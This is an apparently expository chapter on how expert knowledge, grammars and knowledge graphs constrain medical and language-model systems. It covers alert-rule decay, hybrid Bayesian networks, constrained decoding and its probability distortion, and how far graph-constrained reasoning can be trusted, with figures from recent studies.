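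False alerts annoy doctors, who complain. A missing alert is much harder to notice, because the doctor sees the same screen as for a patient who needs no test. Counting alerts helps when one stops suddenly, but a slow decline can be hard to distinguish from random variation. Suppose an alert normally appears 100 times a week. The count will typically vary by about √100 = 10 by chance. If the average falls by one a week, no week looks unusual compared with the one before, yet after a year about half the alerts have gone. Engineers could catch this sooner by regularly entering an invented patient who should trigger the alert, as long as they enter the drug the way a doctor would.

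The amiodarone rule had become outdated even though neither its text nor medical knowledge had changed. To predict what such a rule will do, an engineer has to know every code and outside service it relies on, and someone has to check them whenever another team changes its system. A learned model that used drug codes as inputs could have failed in the same way, because its training data would have had no examples with code 7099. Retraining on newer records might have corrected the model without anyone noticing the problem, while the rule stayed broken until a person edited it.

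### Expert structure against learned structure

Few studies build the same kind of medical model both from expert knowledge and from data. Nzomo and Moodley (2025) did so in *Integrating Knowledge Graphs and Bayesian Networks*, using Boston hospital records to predict atrial fibrillation, a common heart rhythm disorder. A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables joined by arrows, with a table for each variable that gives the probability of each of its values, given the values of the variables that point to it.

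They built three networks. In the first, experts' knowledge determined both the structure and the strength of each influence. Risk factors from the medical literature fed into five groups, such as lifestyle and other diseases, and the groups fed into the overall risk. Each group's risk was a weighted sum:

group risk = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + …

where r is the risk associated with a patient's value for one factor, such as being a smoker, and w is the weight of that factor. In the second network, an algorithm learned the arrows and the probabilities from the records. The third was a hybrid, with the experts' structure but with risks and weights calculated from the records.

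The researchers used 2,242 patients, half of whom later received a diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, and set aside a fifth of them for testing. The published percentages correspond to 449 test patients, 223 with the disorder and 226 without, which gives these counts:

| Network | Accuracy | Cases found, of 223 | False alarms, of 226 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert structure, expert weights | 61.02% | 92 | 44 |
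| Learned structure and probabilities | 78.40% | 185 | 59 |
| Expert structure, weights from data | 75.95% | 194 | 79 |

The learned network was the most accurate, but it classified only 11 more patients correctly than the hybrid, a difference that could be due to chance. The hybrid found nine more cases than the network but raised 20 more false alarms, which may be worthwhile if the follow-up test is cheap and harmless.

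The network with expert weights did much worse, missing more than half the cases. One likely reason is that the weights came from studies of the general population, while these patients had been in intensive care or an emergency department. Sex, diabetes and sleep apnoea are established risk factors but were only weakly associated with the disorder in these records. The cut-off was probably also too high. The network's AUC was 0.74, compared with 0.84 for the learned one, so it ranked patients better than its accuracy suggests. In this test, using the experts' structure reduced accuracy only a little, and most of the loss came from using their numbers.

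Nzomo and Moodley nevertheless prefer the hybrid to the learned network, whose structure they found hard to reconcile with medical knowledge. It contained unexpected links, and some arrows pointed the wrong way. This is their own judgement, as they did not measure agreement with medical knowledge or ask doctors to rate the networks. Wrong-way arrows are also to be expected when an algorithm learns only from records. For two variables A and B,

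P(A) × P(B given A) = P(B) × P(A given B)

so an arrow from A to B can fit the data exactly as well as an arrow from B to A. Such a network can predict well even if its arrows are useless as an account of causes. Nzomo and Moodley also think the learned structure fits this hospital too closely to work well elsewhere. That is plausible, but all their test patients came from the same hospital, so the results cannot confirm it.

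The expert network is easier to check. A cardiologist could spot a likely mistake by reading a single sentence of its published description. Nzomo and Moodley explain that heavy drinking affects the risk much more than smoking does, yet they give smoking a weight of 0.8 and alcohol misuse 0.2. The two numbers seem to be swapped, either in the description or in the network itself.

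## Language models forced to follow a grammar

Software can usually process a language model's answer only if it comes in a fixed format. A hospital database might accept a temperature as a number in the right field, but not a sentence about a slight fever. Developers can request the format in the prompt, but the model may still leave out a bracket or add a remark. Constrained decoding prevents such errors by blocking every token that would break the format. The built-in knowledge is a grammar, a set of rules that defines which strings of characters are valid.

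A common format is JSON, which puts named fields in curly brackets, as in {"temperature": 38.2}. For each form, developers write a schema that lists the fields and the values each accepts, and software translates the schema into a grammar.

### One token at a time

At each step, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the program picks the next token according to these probabilities. Constrained decoding adds two operations before the choice. A parser keeps track of where the text stands in the grammar and works out which tokens could come next, and a mask sets the probability of all the others to zero. The remaining probabilities no longer add up to 1, so the program divides each of them by their sum, α. This is renormalisation. If the model gives a token the probability p, its new probability is

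q = p / α if the grammar permits the token, and q = 0 if not

Suppose a model is about to answer a question about a patient, and the grammar requires JSON that starts with a curly or a square bracket. With invented probabilities, the calculation looks like this:

| Next token | Model's probability | After the mask | After renormalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |
| Sure | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
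| { | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.75 |
| [ | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.25 |

Here α is 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.20.

### What the grammar guarantees

In *Attention Meets Reachability*, Alpay and Senturk (2026) prove that any masked output that ends normally fits the grammar. This holds because the mask permits a token only if the resulting text could begin a valid string, and permits the end marker only when the text is already a complete valid string.

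The condition that the output ends normally matters in practice because developers limit its length. A model can keep opening brackets, each allowed by the grammar, and reach the limit before closing any of them. In *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals*, Dang, Song and colleagues (2026) had a model write function calls (instructions to another program) with a limit of 128 tokens. With an ordinary mask, only about 95% of the calls in JSON fitted the schema. A higher limit may not help. *Stay Within Your Bounds* (2026) raised it from 512 to 4,096 tokens and found that existing methods hardly improved. Dang and colleagues solved the problem with a stricter mask, which allows a token only if the text can still reach a valid ending within the limit. All their calls then fitted the schema, and generation took only about 10% longer than with no mask.

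The guarantee also depends on translating the schema into a grammar correctly. *DConstrain* (2026) found 124 schemas for which XGrammar, a widely used program for constrained decoding, accepted JSON that broke the schema. One schema required a set of named fields, but XGrammar accepted the number 0 on its own. These schemas came from a deliberate search for such failures, so the count does not show how common they are.

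Even a perfect translation guarantees only the form of the output. If a patient's temperature is 38.2, a schema that requires a number will also accept 3.82. One that requires a number between 30 and 45 will reject 3.82 but still accept the incorrect 36.8. More detailed grammars can guarantee more. Li, Rahili and Zhao (2025), in *Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding*, built a parser that also tracks which variables a program has defined and the type of value each one holds. With some restrictions on the programming language, they could prove that a model's scripts for a video game would run without errors, but not that the scripts would do what the game's designer wanted.

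### How masking changes the odds

The mask checks whether a token can lead to a valid ending, but not how likely that ending is. Dang and colleagues illustrate the effect with a model that writes three digits, each of them 0 or 1 with equal probability. The grammar requires exactly one 1, which leaves 001, 010 and 100. The model on its own writes each of these with probability 1/8, so a fair restriction would give each a probability of 1/3. Masking gives a different result:

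| String | First digit | Second digit | Third digit | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 001 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/4 |
| 010 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/4 |
| 100 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |

Both first digits can lead to a valid string, so the mask leaves each with a probability of 1/2. The only valid string that starts with 1 is 100, so it gets a probability of 1/2, while the two valid strings that start with 0 split the remaining 1/2.

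*AdapTrack* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a programmer who wants the rank of a matrix and is using version 2.0 of PyTorch, a library for neural networks. The model's first choice, with a probability of 57.44%, is matrix_rank, a function this version no longer has. Its second choice, with a probability of 19.21%, is the correct function, linalg.matrix_rank. But with masking, the most likely result is matrix_power, which calculates something else and whose probability rises from 0.20% to 57.70%. The mask lets the model start with "matrix" because several valid names do. Once the model has written "matrix_", the mask blocks "rank", and "power" is the most likely remaining option.

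### The size of the distortion

A standard measure of how far one set of probabilities has moved from another is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a single step of masking, it is

KL = Σ q log(q / p)

where the sum runs over the permitted tokens. For each of these, q = p / α, so the ratio q / p is always 1/α. Since the q's add up to 1,

KL = Σ q log(1/α) = log(1/α)

If the model gives all its probability to permitted tokens, α is 1 and the distortion is zero. The distortion is about 1.6 when α is 0.2, as in the bracket example, and about 4.6 when α is 0.01. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (Reddy, Walker and colleagues, 2026) uses this result and shows that the distortion of a whole output is the sum of the distortions at each step, averaged over the outputs that masking produces.

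Masking divides the model's original probability for a valid string by the product of the α's at each step. For 001 and 010, one step has α = 1/2, so each string's probability rises from 1/8 to 1/4. For 100, two steps have α = 1/2, so its probability rises from 1/8 to 1/2.

A small α is therefore not harmful in itself. If every valid answer starts with the same bracket, forcing that bracket divides all their probabilities by the same number and leaves their order unchanged. Masking favours some valid answers over others only when the products differ. Some distortion is unavoidable, because any method must exclude the invalid strings. In the three-digit example, the distortion averages 1.04 with masking and would be log(8/3), or 0.98, with the fair probabilities of 1/3.

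### Why exact correction is out of reach

To get fair probabilities, a program would have to multiply each permitted token's probability by h, the chance that the model would reach a valid ending if it continued freely from there. In the three-digit example, two of the four continuations after a 0 are valid, so h = 1/2. After a 1, only one is valid, so h = 1/4. This gives

- first digit 0: 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4
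- first digit 1: 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8

Renormalised, these become 2/3 and 1/3, and each valid string ends up with 1/3.

To calculate h exactly for a real model, the program would have to add up the probabilities of all valid endings. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and 20 tokens still to write, there are 100,000²⁰ = 10¹⁰⁰ possible endings. A simple alternative is to let the model write freely and discard invalid outputs until a valid one appears. This gives the right probabilities, but if one output in a thousand is valid, it takes a thousand attempts on average.

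One recent method, from Dang and colleagues, approximates h by training a simpler statistical model to imitate the language model, then calculating h for the simpler model. It also generates several drafts in parallel, regularly dropping those that masking has made too likely and duplicating others. On a test of turning questions into database queries, accuracy rose from 67.2% to 69.1% with eight drafts but fell from 59.8% to 56.2% with one. Calculating h also made generation 3 to 10 times slower than with no mask.

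Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Parser Already Knows*, estimate h from the parser's state. They let the model write 1,000 texts freely, record which are valid, and train a small program to predict validity from the parser's position and the next token. On 14 grammars for a logic task, their results were on average four to five times closer to the fair probabilities than masking's, at about the same speed. On database queries, the simplest version that used the parser's state did better in three cases out of four. They measured only how closely the output followed the model's own probabilities, not whether it was correct.

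AdapTrack, the method Li and colleagues propose, goes back and changes earlier tokens. When the mask blocks "rank" after "matrix_", the program recalculates the probability of having started with "matrix", which falls from 60.46% to 0.55%. It will then almost certainly delete "matrix" and try another word. Compared with masking, AdapTrack improved accuracy by up to 38.93% on code from GitHub and by up to 7.84% on HumanEval, a general programming test.

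*GrammarRL* (Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues, 2026) instead trains the model to suit the grammar. It rewards valid outputs to which the original model assigns high probability and from which that model could reconstruct the input. Scores rose by an average of 9.8 points on three tasks, although this average mixes different scales. The trained model runs as fast as before, and the mask still guarantees the format.

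### Whether a fixed format lowers accuracy

Researchers disagree about how much a fixed format harms a model's answers, partly because they compare different things. Reddy and colleagues tested six open models on MATH500, a set of competition problems. The table gives the percentage of correct answers when the model wrote freely, when the prompt asked for JSON, and when a mask also enforced that format. In the last column, the model wrote a free draft and then filled in the form with the draft in view.

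| Model size (weights) | Free text | JSON requested | JSON enforced | Free draft, then JSON enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 24.6 | 20.6 | 6.0 | 19.8 |
| 1.5 billion | 45.6 | 41.4 | 15.0 | 38.2 |
| 3 billion | 54.2 | 50.3 | 33.4 | 46.8 |
| 7 billion | 71.4 | 71.2 | 43.6 | 52.8 |
| 8 billion | 39.2 | 38.0 | 28.6 | 35.0 |
| 14 billion | 76.0 | 70.8 | 47.6 | 58.6 |

Asking for JSON lowered scores by at most 5.2 points, and enforcing it lowered them by another 9 to 28. This seems to contradict *Constrained Decoding* (2026), which found that masking matched or beat unmasked generation, with gains of up to 17.4%, when the prompt and expected format stayed the same.

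Much of the conflict comes from how the researchers count correct answers. The second column of the table includes correct answers in the wrong format. In another test, Reddy and colleagues counted an answer only if both its content and its format were right. This stricter count matters when another program has to read the answer, because that program can't use a correct solution in the wrong format. On MATH500, the largest model then scored 47.0% with the format requested and 47.6% with it enforced, and masking lowered no model's score by more than 0.4 points. But on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, masking lowered the largest model's score from 91.1% to 86.4% under the same strict count.

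Letting the model draft freely before imposing the grammar helps more than any of the corrections for bias. On GSM8K, it raised the smallest model's score from 15.2% to 39.0% and the largest's from 86.4% to 95.2%. Reddy and colleagues attribute this to α. With a draft in its context, the model gives brackets and field names a much higher probability, so forcing them distorts the rest of the output less.

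A draft also lets the model work through the problem before it fills in the form. In one of the paper's examples, the problem is 3(2x − 1) = 81 and the form has a single field for the answer. With masking alone, the model answers 27, which is the value of 2x − 1 rather than x. With a draft, it gives the correct answer, 14. Correcting the bias would probably not have helped, because 27 and 14 fit the form equally well.

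The draft did not recover all the lost accuracy on MATH500. The largest model scored 58.6% with a draft and 76.0% in free text, although the draft should have contained much the same reasoning. Some answers were probably lost in the conversion to JSON, perhaps because mathematical notation often uses backslashes, which have a special meaning in JSON.

*The Format Tax* (2026) tested ten models on mathematics, science, logic puzzles and writing. Most open-weight models, which anyone can download, lost accuracy when they had to use a fixed format, whether or not a mask enforced it. Recent closed models lost almost none. Letting a model reason before it filled in the format recovered most of the loss. The method in *Thinking Before Constraining* (2026) switches on the mask only after the model has finished its unconstrained answer. It always produced the right format and used only 5 to 20 extra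 tokens.

The drawbacks of a fixed format therefore mainly affect small models, which companies often run on their own computers. *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (2026) found that masking eliminated malformed output in five such models, but not wrong content. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) also warns of wrong answers in a valid schema. These can be worse than malformed answers, because software rejects malformed JSON at once but stores a well-formed mistake without raising an error.

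### Forms without a right answer

A grammar can itself contain mistakes, and the model then has to reproduce them. Suppose a hospital's form has a required field "smoker" that accepts only "yes" or "no", and a patient's notes do not mention smoking. With invented probabilities, the model's choice looks like this:

| Value | Model's probability | Form without "unknown" | Form with "unknown" |
|---|---|---|---|
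| unknown | 0.90 | 0 | 0.92 |
| no | 0.06 | 0.75 | 0.06 |
| yes | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.02 |
| anything else | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |

The model gave "unknown" a probability of 90%, but the database will record "no" three times out of four and "yes" the rest of the time. A recorded "no" will look the same as one from a patient who told a nurse that she had never smoked. The missing option is an inherited error, but it is easy to find because anyone can read the schema and see that it does not allow "unknown". The program could also store α with each value. Here α is only 0.08, so a reader could see that the model had put most of its probability on answers the schema does not allow.

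*PhantomFill* (2026) tested such forms on questions that had no supporting evidence. When the form had a required field for people's sentiment, the model invented a value in all 40 trials. When the form also had an option for insufficient evidence, GPT-5.5 chose it every time, but nine open models still invented values in 60 to 100% of trials, and Claude Sonnet did so in 90%. Developers therefore need to include an "unknown" option and test whether their model uses it.

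Some instructions require models to invent a value. *SO-Bench* (2025), a test of extracting data from images, tells models to enter the first permitted value on the schema's list if they cannot find the value for a required field and the schema has no default. In the smoking example, a model that could not find the answer would enter "yes" or "no" depending on which the schema listed first.

Requiring a minimum list length has a similar effect. *Padding to k* (2026) tested eight open models on extracting items from documents, some of which contained fewer items than the schema required. Even on documents that a model had handled perfectly without a minimum, adding one made it pad about a third of its lists. Allowing "N/A" as an entry reduced padding under an enforced minimum from 90.1% to 51.0%. Much of the padding is real text from the document, so checking that each entry appears there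 catches only about half the padded lists.

Field names can change the answers too. Le (2026), in *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding*, renamed one field from "steps" to an instruction to solve the problem step by step, without changing the form's structure. On GSM8K, one model's accuracy rose from 81.3% to 89.1%, while another's fell from 60.5% to 48.5%. The name affects the result because the model has to write it before the value, and everything the model has written influences what comes next. Whoever writes the grammar controls what the model can write, so developers need to secure the grammar as carefully as the model.

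### A missing zero in a clinical form

Karim and Uzuner (2026), in *MasonNLP at MEDIQA-SYNUR 2026*, used language models to turn 199 transcripts of conversations between nurses and patients into structured records. The schema had 193 possible fields, from oxygen saturation to mobility. Instead of masking tokens, they put the schema in the prompt and then used a program to remove entries that did not fit it.

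The best system, which used GPT-5.2, made 485 omissions and 608 false entries. Of these, 147 omissions and 159 false entries came from mismatched field numbers. In the reference answers, some low field numbers had a leading zero, such as 03 where the system wrote 3. When the system correctly filled in field 3, the scoring program counted a false entry under 3 and an omission under 03.

The system's F1 score, which combines the share of its entries that were right with the share of expected entries it found, was 80.4%. If each of the 147 omissions had a counterpart among the false entries, matching the numbers would raise the score to about 85.6%. Having the model check its own work added only 0.09 points.

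The mismatch also makes it harder to see what the model is bad at. "Respiratory interventions" was the most common field among both omissions and false entries. It is field number 3, so many of those errors probably came from the missing zero rather than from a poor understanding of breathing support.

Karim and Uzuner also tried shortening the schema to the fields that seemed relevant to each transcript. When GPT-5.2 had no worked examples, this raised the share of expected entries it found from 73% to 84% but lowered the share of its entries that were right from 82% to 70%. They think the short list worked like a checklist, making the model more likely to fill in fields even when the evidence was weak.

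### Rules against contradictions

Rules can also apply to whole sentences. *Clinical Reasoning Under a Partially Observed Objective* (George, Arun and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that writes reports on dental scans by selecting sentences from earlier reports. Without further rules, the program produced a report that described the same two teeth as missing, partly impacted and fully erupted. The scoring method encouraged this because it scored each sentence separately, so a report could earn credit for whichever claim was true.

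The researchers therefore banned pairs of sentences that contradict each other, such as one that calls a tooth absent and another that describes it. Removing one wrongly encoded statement raised the score from 0.4023 to 0.4061, a gain of only about 1%. The researchers estimated the score themselves because they did not have access to the competition's main scoring program. The rules are still useful because a report that contradicts itself must be wrong somewhere.

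Such rules work only if the program interprets the sentences correctly. The reports were translated from Italian, in which *incluso* can describe an impacted tooth. The program's hand-built vocabulary therefore treated the English word "included" as a sign of impaction, even in sentences about which parts of the jaw the scan included. The program found impaction in 16.3% of the phrases, but in only 4.5% after the researchers required a tooth number next to the word. It also read words for a missing tooth as a negation, which reversed the meaning of 4.4% of the phrases. A rule against contradictions that relied on those readings could have removed a true sentence and kept a false one.

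## Language models confined to a knowledge graph

A grammar can force a language model to write a well-formed answer, but it can't ensure that the answer is true. To control the content as well, some designers restrict the model to facts from a knowledge graph, a store of triples such as (amiodarone, can damage, thyroid gland). Triples that share an entity form paths, and a path can contain the information needed to answer a question when no single triple does.

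Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Graph-constrained Reasoning*, use a mask to block every path that is not in the graph. They describe the result as reasoning with "zero hallucination", but they define hallucination more narrowly than the usual sense of a false statement that a model presents as fact.

### From a graph to permitted paths

Suppose someone asks which hormone the heart drug amiodarone might affect. A program finds the entity named in the question and collects every path of up to two steps that starts from it. It writes the paths as text, splits the text into tokens and stores them in a prefix tree, which keeps shared beginnings only once. For a tiny invented graph, the tree looks like this:

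```
amiodarone
├─ treats → atrial fibrillation
│     ├─ is a → heart rhythm disorder
│     └─ raises the risk of → stroke
└─ can damage → thyroid gland
      └─ produces → thyroxine
```

A language model then writes a path under the mask. After "amiodarone can damage", the tree has only one continuation, so the mask blocks every token except the one that starts "thyroid gland". Like a grammar, the mask can distort the relative probabilities of the permitted paths.

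Once the path is complete, the program removes the mask and the model freely writes a proposed answer. Luo and colleagues have the model produce ten paths in parallel, each with its own proposed answer. A second, more powerful model reads all ten paths and their answers, then writes the final answer, also without a mask.

The model that writes the paths needs training, so Luo and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model with 8 billion weights on about 210,000 examples. Each example consists of a question, its answer and a shortest path between them in Freebase, a general-purpose knowledge graph. The graph stays outside the weights, and building a tree takes about 0.3 seconds per question. An engineer can therefore correct a wrong triple, and the next tree will include the correction without retraining.

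### Accuracy with and without the mask

Luo and colleagues tested the method on WebQSP and the harder CWQ, two sets of questions about Freebase facts. The table shows the percentage of questions for which each system's output included at least one correct answer.

| System | WebQSP | CWQ |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT alone | 59.3 | 34.7 |
| ChatGPT, most common of several answers | 83.5 | 56.0 |
| Best earlier method using a graph | 90.7 | 69.5 |
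| Graph-constrained, ChatGPT answers | 92.6 | 72.7 |
| Graph-constrained, GPT-4o-mini answers | 92.2 | 75.8 |

The mask does not account for all of the large gap between this system and ChatGPT alone, because the model that writes the paths had trained on questions from the same two collections and ChatGPT had not. Removing only the mask is a fairer test, and it lowered accuracy considerably on WebQSP but made almost no difference on CWQ.

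When the original Llama model wrote the paths using the mask, the system answered only 28% of WebQSP questions correctly, compared with 93% after fine-tuning. In both cases, the mask guaranteed that every path was in the graph. ChatGPT did better with no paths, which suggests that valid but irrelevant paths misled it.

For the medical test, Luo and colleagues used only 100 questions from MedQA, a collection of medical exam questions, and a graph with about 50,000 triples. Accuracy rose from 64 to 66% with ChatGPT and from 75 to 79% with GPT-4o-mini. A score near 75% on 100 questions typically varies by about four points by chance, so the test does not establish that the graph helped. The gains on general knowledge were somewhat larger, at three to seven points, also on 100 questions per set. Luo and colleagues suggest that medical graphs require specialised knowledge that their path-writing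 model lacked.

### What "zero hallucination" covers

Luo and colleagues define reasoning as having zero hallucination if every path the model writes is in the graph. They argue that the facts in knowledge graphs are usually verified, so a path that agrees with the graph should also agree with the world. However, they acknowledge among their limitations that graphs often lack facts and contain incorrect ones. Their definition would therefore count a path built on a false triple as free of hallucination and a true statement missing from the graph as a hallucination.

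They report that 100% of the reasoning paths were faithful, meaning that they were in the graph. They calculated this only for questions the system answered correctly, but the mask would give the same 100% for wrong answers. Without the mask, only 48.1% of the correct answers on CWQ came with a path that was in the graph. In one example, the model correctly answered that a football player came from Mobile, Alabama, but wrote a path giving Tampa as his birthplace. The mask prevents this kind of false explanation if the graph has the right birthplace.

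The mask does not guarantee that the final answer is correct, because both models write their answers without it. Luo and colleagues illustrate a path with Alice, who is married to Bob, the father of Charlie, and infer that Alice could be Charlie's mother. She could also be his stepmother, so even if both triples are true, the conclusion needs an extra step that is not in the graph.

Two of the system's errors reported in the paper show other ways a valid path can lead to a wrong answer. When asked which electorate the Australian politician Anna Bligh represented, the system followed a correct path about her government post and answered "Queensland" instead of "South Brisbane". When asked who plays Ken Barlow in the television series *Coronation Street*, it answered "Ken Barlow" because the graph did not list the actor.

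A model may also ignore the graph when writing its answer. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding on Graphs*, built a similar system that applies the mask to each triple but not to the comments in between. When the graph contained no plausible answer, their models relied on what they had learned in training. Li and colleagues removed questions whose answers were missing from the graph in order to measure reasoning on graphs, so their scores do not show how the system behaves when the graph lacks the answer.

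The path still makes auditing easier, because a reader can check two triples much faster than a page of free-form reasoning and can trace a wrong triple to its entry in the graph. But the second model receives ten paths and can also draw on what it learned in training, so nobody can tell from the output which path produced the answer, or whether any did.

### How false facts add up along a path

Small error rates in a graph grow along a path. If 2% of the triples are false and the errors are independent, the chance that a three-step path contains at least one false step is

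1 − 0.98³ ≈ 0.059

or about 6%. That is for a carefully curated source, since 2% is close to the error rates that checkers found in hand-curated databases of microbes. If 20% of the triples were false, as is possible where programs copy entries, the figure would be 49%.

Reading several paths does not necessarily help. Ten two-step paths with no triples in common contain 20 triples. If each triple independently has a 2% chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. The second model may detect that one path conflicts with the other nine. Copied errors, however, are not independent. At the same overall error rate, they would affect fewer questions, but several paths for the same question could share the same mistake and seem to confirm one another.

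Ma, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Worry About Quality*, tested how false triples affect systems that search a graph for evidence. Language models, not curators, build these graphs by extracting triples from text, and the systems do not use a mask. The researchers corrupted 10 to 50% of the triples, for example by changing Marie Curie's birthplace from Warsaw to Paris. Four existing systems became less accurate, especially when the false triples were close to the entities in the question. The accuracy of the researchers' own system, CS-RAG, stayed nearly the same.

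A related test helps explain why. Ma and colleagues had five language models of different ability each extract a graph from the same text, then used each graph to answer HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from several passages. The table gives the F1 scores of CS-RAG and an earlier system, HippoRAG2. The last column gives the share of reasoning steps that CS-RAG resolved from the graph.

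| Model that built the graph | HippoRAG2 | CS-RAG | Steps resolved from the graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-1.7B | 22.8 | 66.4 | 15.6% |
| Qwen-3-14B | 46.5 | 68.0 | 38.9% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 58.6 | 68.9 | 52.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 64.7 | 69.8 | 61.5% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash-lite | 66.2 | 70.6 | 60.4% |

At each step, CS-RAG gives the candidate triples probabilities p that add up to 1, and calculates

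N = 1 / Σ p²

Two equally likely candidates give N = 2, while probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give N ≈ 1.2. If N is above a threshold (2 in this test), no candidate stands out clearly enough, so CS-RAG searches the original text instead. With the worst graph, it did this for most steps. Even when CS-RAG uses the graph to find evidence, the model that writes the answer reads the passages the triples came from. CS-RAG therefore tolerates a bad graph largely by relying on it less.

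The check measures how clearly one candidate stands out, not whether it is true, so a false triple with no competitors gives N = 1 and passes. On HotpotQA, roughly a tenth of the steps that passed had no candidate that the evidence supported.

Graph-constrained reasoning has no such fallback. If the graph gives Paris as Marie Curie's birthplace, the mask permits "Paris" and blocks "Warsaw", even if the model assigns Warsaw a probability of 99%. The second model may still correct the mistake from memory, but only because the designers left it unconstrained. Neither Luo and colleagues nor Ma and colleagues tested a masked model on a graph with deliberately added false facts, so their results don't show how often the second model would correct them.

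### When true facts are missing

Deleting facts can do as much damage as adding false ones, depending on which facts are deleted. In *MissDiag*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026) gave 13 systems 1,050 questions, each with a small graph of supporting facts, and then removed up to 30% of the facts in different ways. Removing facts at random lowered F1 by 1.9 to 12.1 points. Removing those closest to the answer hurt every system the most, lowering F1 by 10.3 to 21.3 points.

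Qwen2.5-14B, an ordinary language model that received the triples in its prompt, had the highest score with the complete graph, 90.0, but it still lost 17.0 points when the facts near the answer were missing. The four ordinary language models lost an average of 26.7 points on questions with small graphs, which hold only a few supporting facts, and 7.4 points on questions with large ones, probably because a large graph offers other routes to the same answer.

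Removing facts around the entities in the question, but not next to the answer, did little harm and sometimes helped. NSM, a trained graph model, improved by 24.1 points. Wang and colleagues suggest that such facts can distract a model. An average over all kinds of missing facts would hide these differences, so a hospital checking whether a graph is complete enough would have to look at the facts its own questions depend on.

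None of the 13 systems used a mask. Missing triples could affect a masked model more, because it cannot write a path through one even if it has learned the fact. The second model in such a system might partly make up for this, as with false facts.

One remedy is to let a language model fill the gaps and admit only facts that some text supports. Luo and colleagues also suggest comparing graphs with documents and other sources to detect errors. But Kang, Fu and Zhao (2026), in *When Correct Edges Cannot Be Verified*, found that text is a poor test of whether a triple is true. They deleted 20 or 40% of the important triples from Freebase graphs, so they knew which facts were missing, and had language models restore them. When they searched a large collection of text, they found no supporting passage for between 76 and 96% of the correctly restored facts. For many Freebase facts, no single passage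 names both entities, or little has been written about the subject.

Kang and colleagues' program rejects a restored fact if it finds too little support for it in text. Between 15 and 21% of the facts it admitted exactly matched a deleted one, compared with 3 to 14% for a system that added facts from memory without checking. Checking against text gives an auditor a source to look up for each new fact, but 24 to 50% of the facts the program rejected were correct.

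Rejecting those facts had no detectable effect on accuracy. Kang and colleagues traced which facts the answers depended on and found that 95 to 97% of the correct answers did not depend on any unsupported added fact. The systems had reached these answers through other facts or from memory.

### Whether models use the graph at all

As with pathway-wired networks, researchers can test whether a model uses its graph by scrambling the graph and seeing whether anything changes.

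In *Learning to Deceive Knowledge Graph Augmented Models via Targeted Perturbation*, Raman, Chan and colleagues (2020) did this with question-answering systems that combined BERT, a small language model of the time, with a network that read part of a common-sense graph. They trained each system on the real graph, froze its weights, and then altered every triple in the graph. The table gives the accuracy of one of their two systems, MHGRN, on two sets of questions.

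| Graph at test time | OpenBookQA | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|
| Text model trained without a graph | 62.0 | 53.4 |
| Original graph | 68.0 | 57.2 |
| Relations swapped at random | 67.3 | 53.4 |
| All but ten triples deleted | 67.6 | 51.0 |
| Relations replaced by a trained program | 67.7 | 55.5 |

On OpenBookQA, the system kept almost all of its advantage with only ten triples left in the entire graph, so the advantage is very unlikely to have come from facts it looked up during the test. Training with the graph may have improved the part of the system that reads text.

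The CommonsenseQA results are more mixed. Swapping relations at random eliminated the benefit of the graph, so the system did depend on it there. This makes sense because CommonsenseQA's questions are based on the same graph. But when Raman and colleagues trained a program to replace relations with implausible ones while keeping accuracy high, accuracy fell by less than two points. In one case, the program changed the relation between "print" and "handwritten" from "antonym" to "not desires".

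Raman and colleagues also asked people to rate the paths the system had weighted most heavily. On a scale from 0 to 1, paths from the original graph scored about 0.36 for making sense and about 0.1 for being relevant to the question. A system can therefore show a path from a curated graph next to a correct answer even when the path doesn't explain that answer.

Recent language models seem to respond more to the order of a path. In *HypoKG* (Okonkwo, Okunoye and Arpinar, 2026), six models wrote hypotheses about how an enzyme might be connected to a rare disease. The researchers combined the KEGG, Rhea and UniProt databases into one graph and selected 550 paths from enzymes to diseases. The models were given either the whole path or only the enzyme and the disease. Other language models scored each hypothesis from 1 to 5 on five criteria, including whether it claimed more than the available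 evidence justified.

For 518 of the paths, Okonkwo and colleagues kept the enzyme and the disease in place but shuffled the steps between them. In one version of the task, the average evidence score fell from 2.81 to 2.01. It fell most for the stronger models, by 1.11 points for Qwen3-235B and 0.94 for Claude Sonnet. In the other version, the score for BioMistral-7B, the smallest model, did not fall significantly. Novelty scores did not change significantly, so shuffling did not make the hypotheses worse in every way.

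This is good evidence that the stronger models used the order of the steps, but the size of the effect is harder to interpret. The evidence score compares a claim with the evidence behind it, and a shuffled path is poor evidence for almost any claim. If the judges compared the hypotheses with the shuffled paths, scores would have fallen somewhat even for a model that ignored the path. BioMistral-7B showed no such effect, which suggests that this is not the whole explanation, although its score was already low with the real paths and had less room to fall.

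Models that saw only the enzyme and the disease scored higher overall than those that saw the whole path, averaging 16.7 points out of 25 compared with about 15. The models without the path wrote more original and relevant hypotheses, but went beyond the evidence. Three experts reviewed a sample of 55 paths and unanimously judged the hypotheses written without the path to be speculative in 50 cases. A developer who looked only at the total score would have removed the path, even though it kept the models closer to the evidence.

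The paths were also less well supported than their origin suggests. Experts found none of the 550 invalid, but considered only about 40% directly supported at every step. In the rest, at least one step went through a heavily connected entry and needed interpretation. A mask would still have permitted all of these paths, because each link was in a database.

### Training a clinical model against a graph

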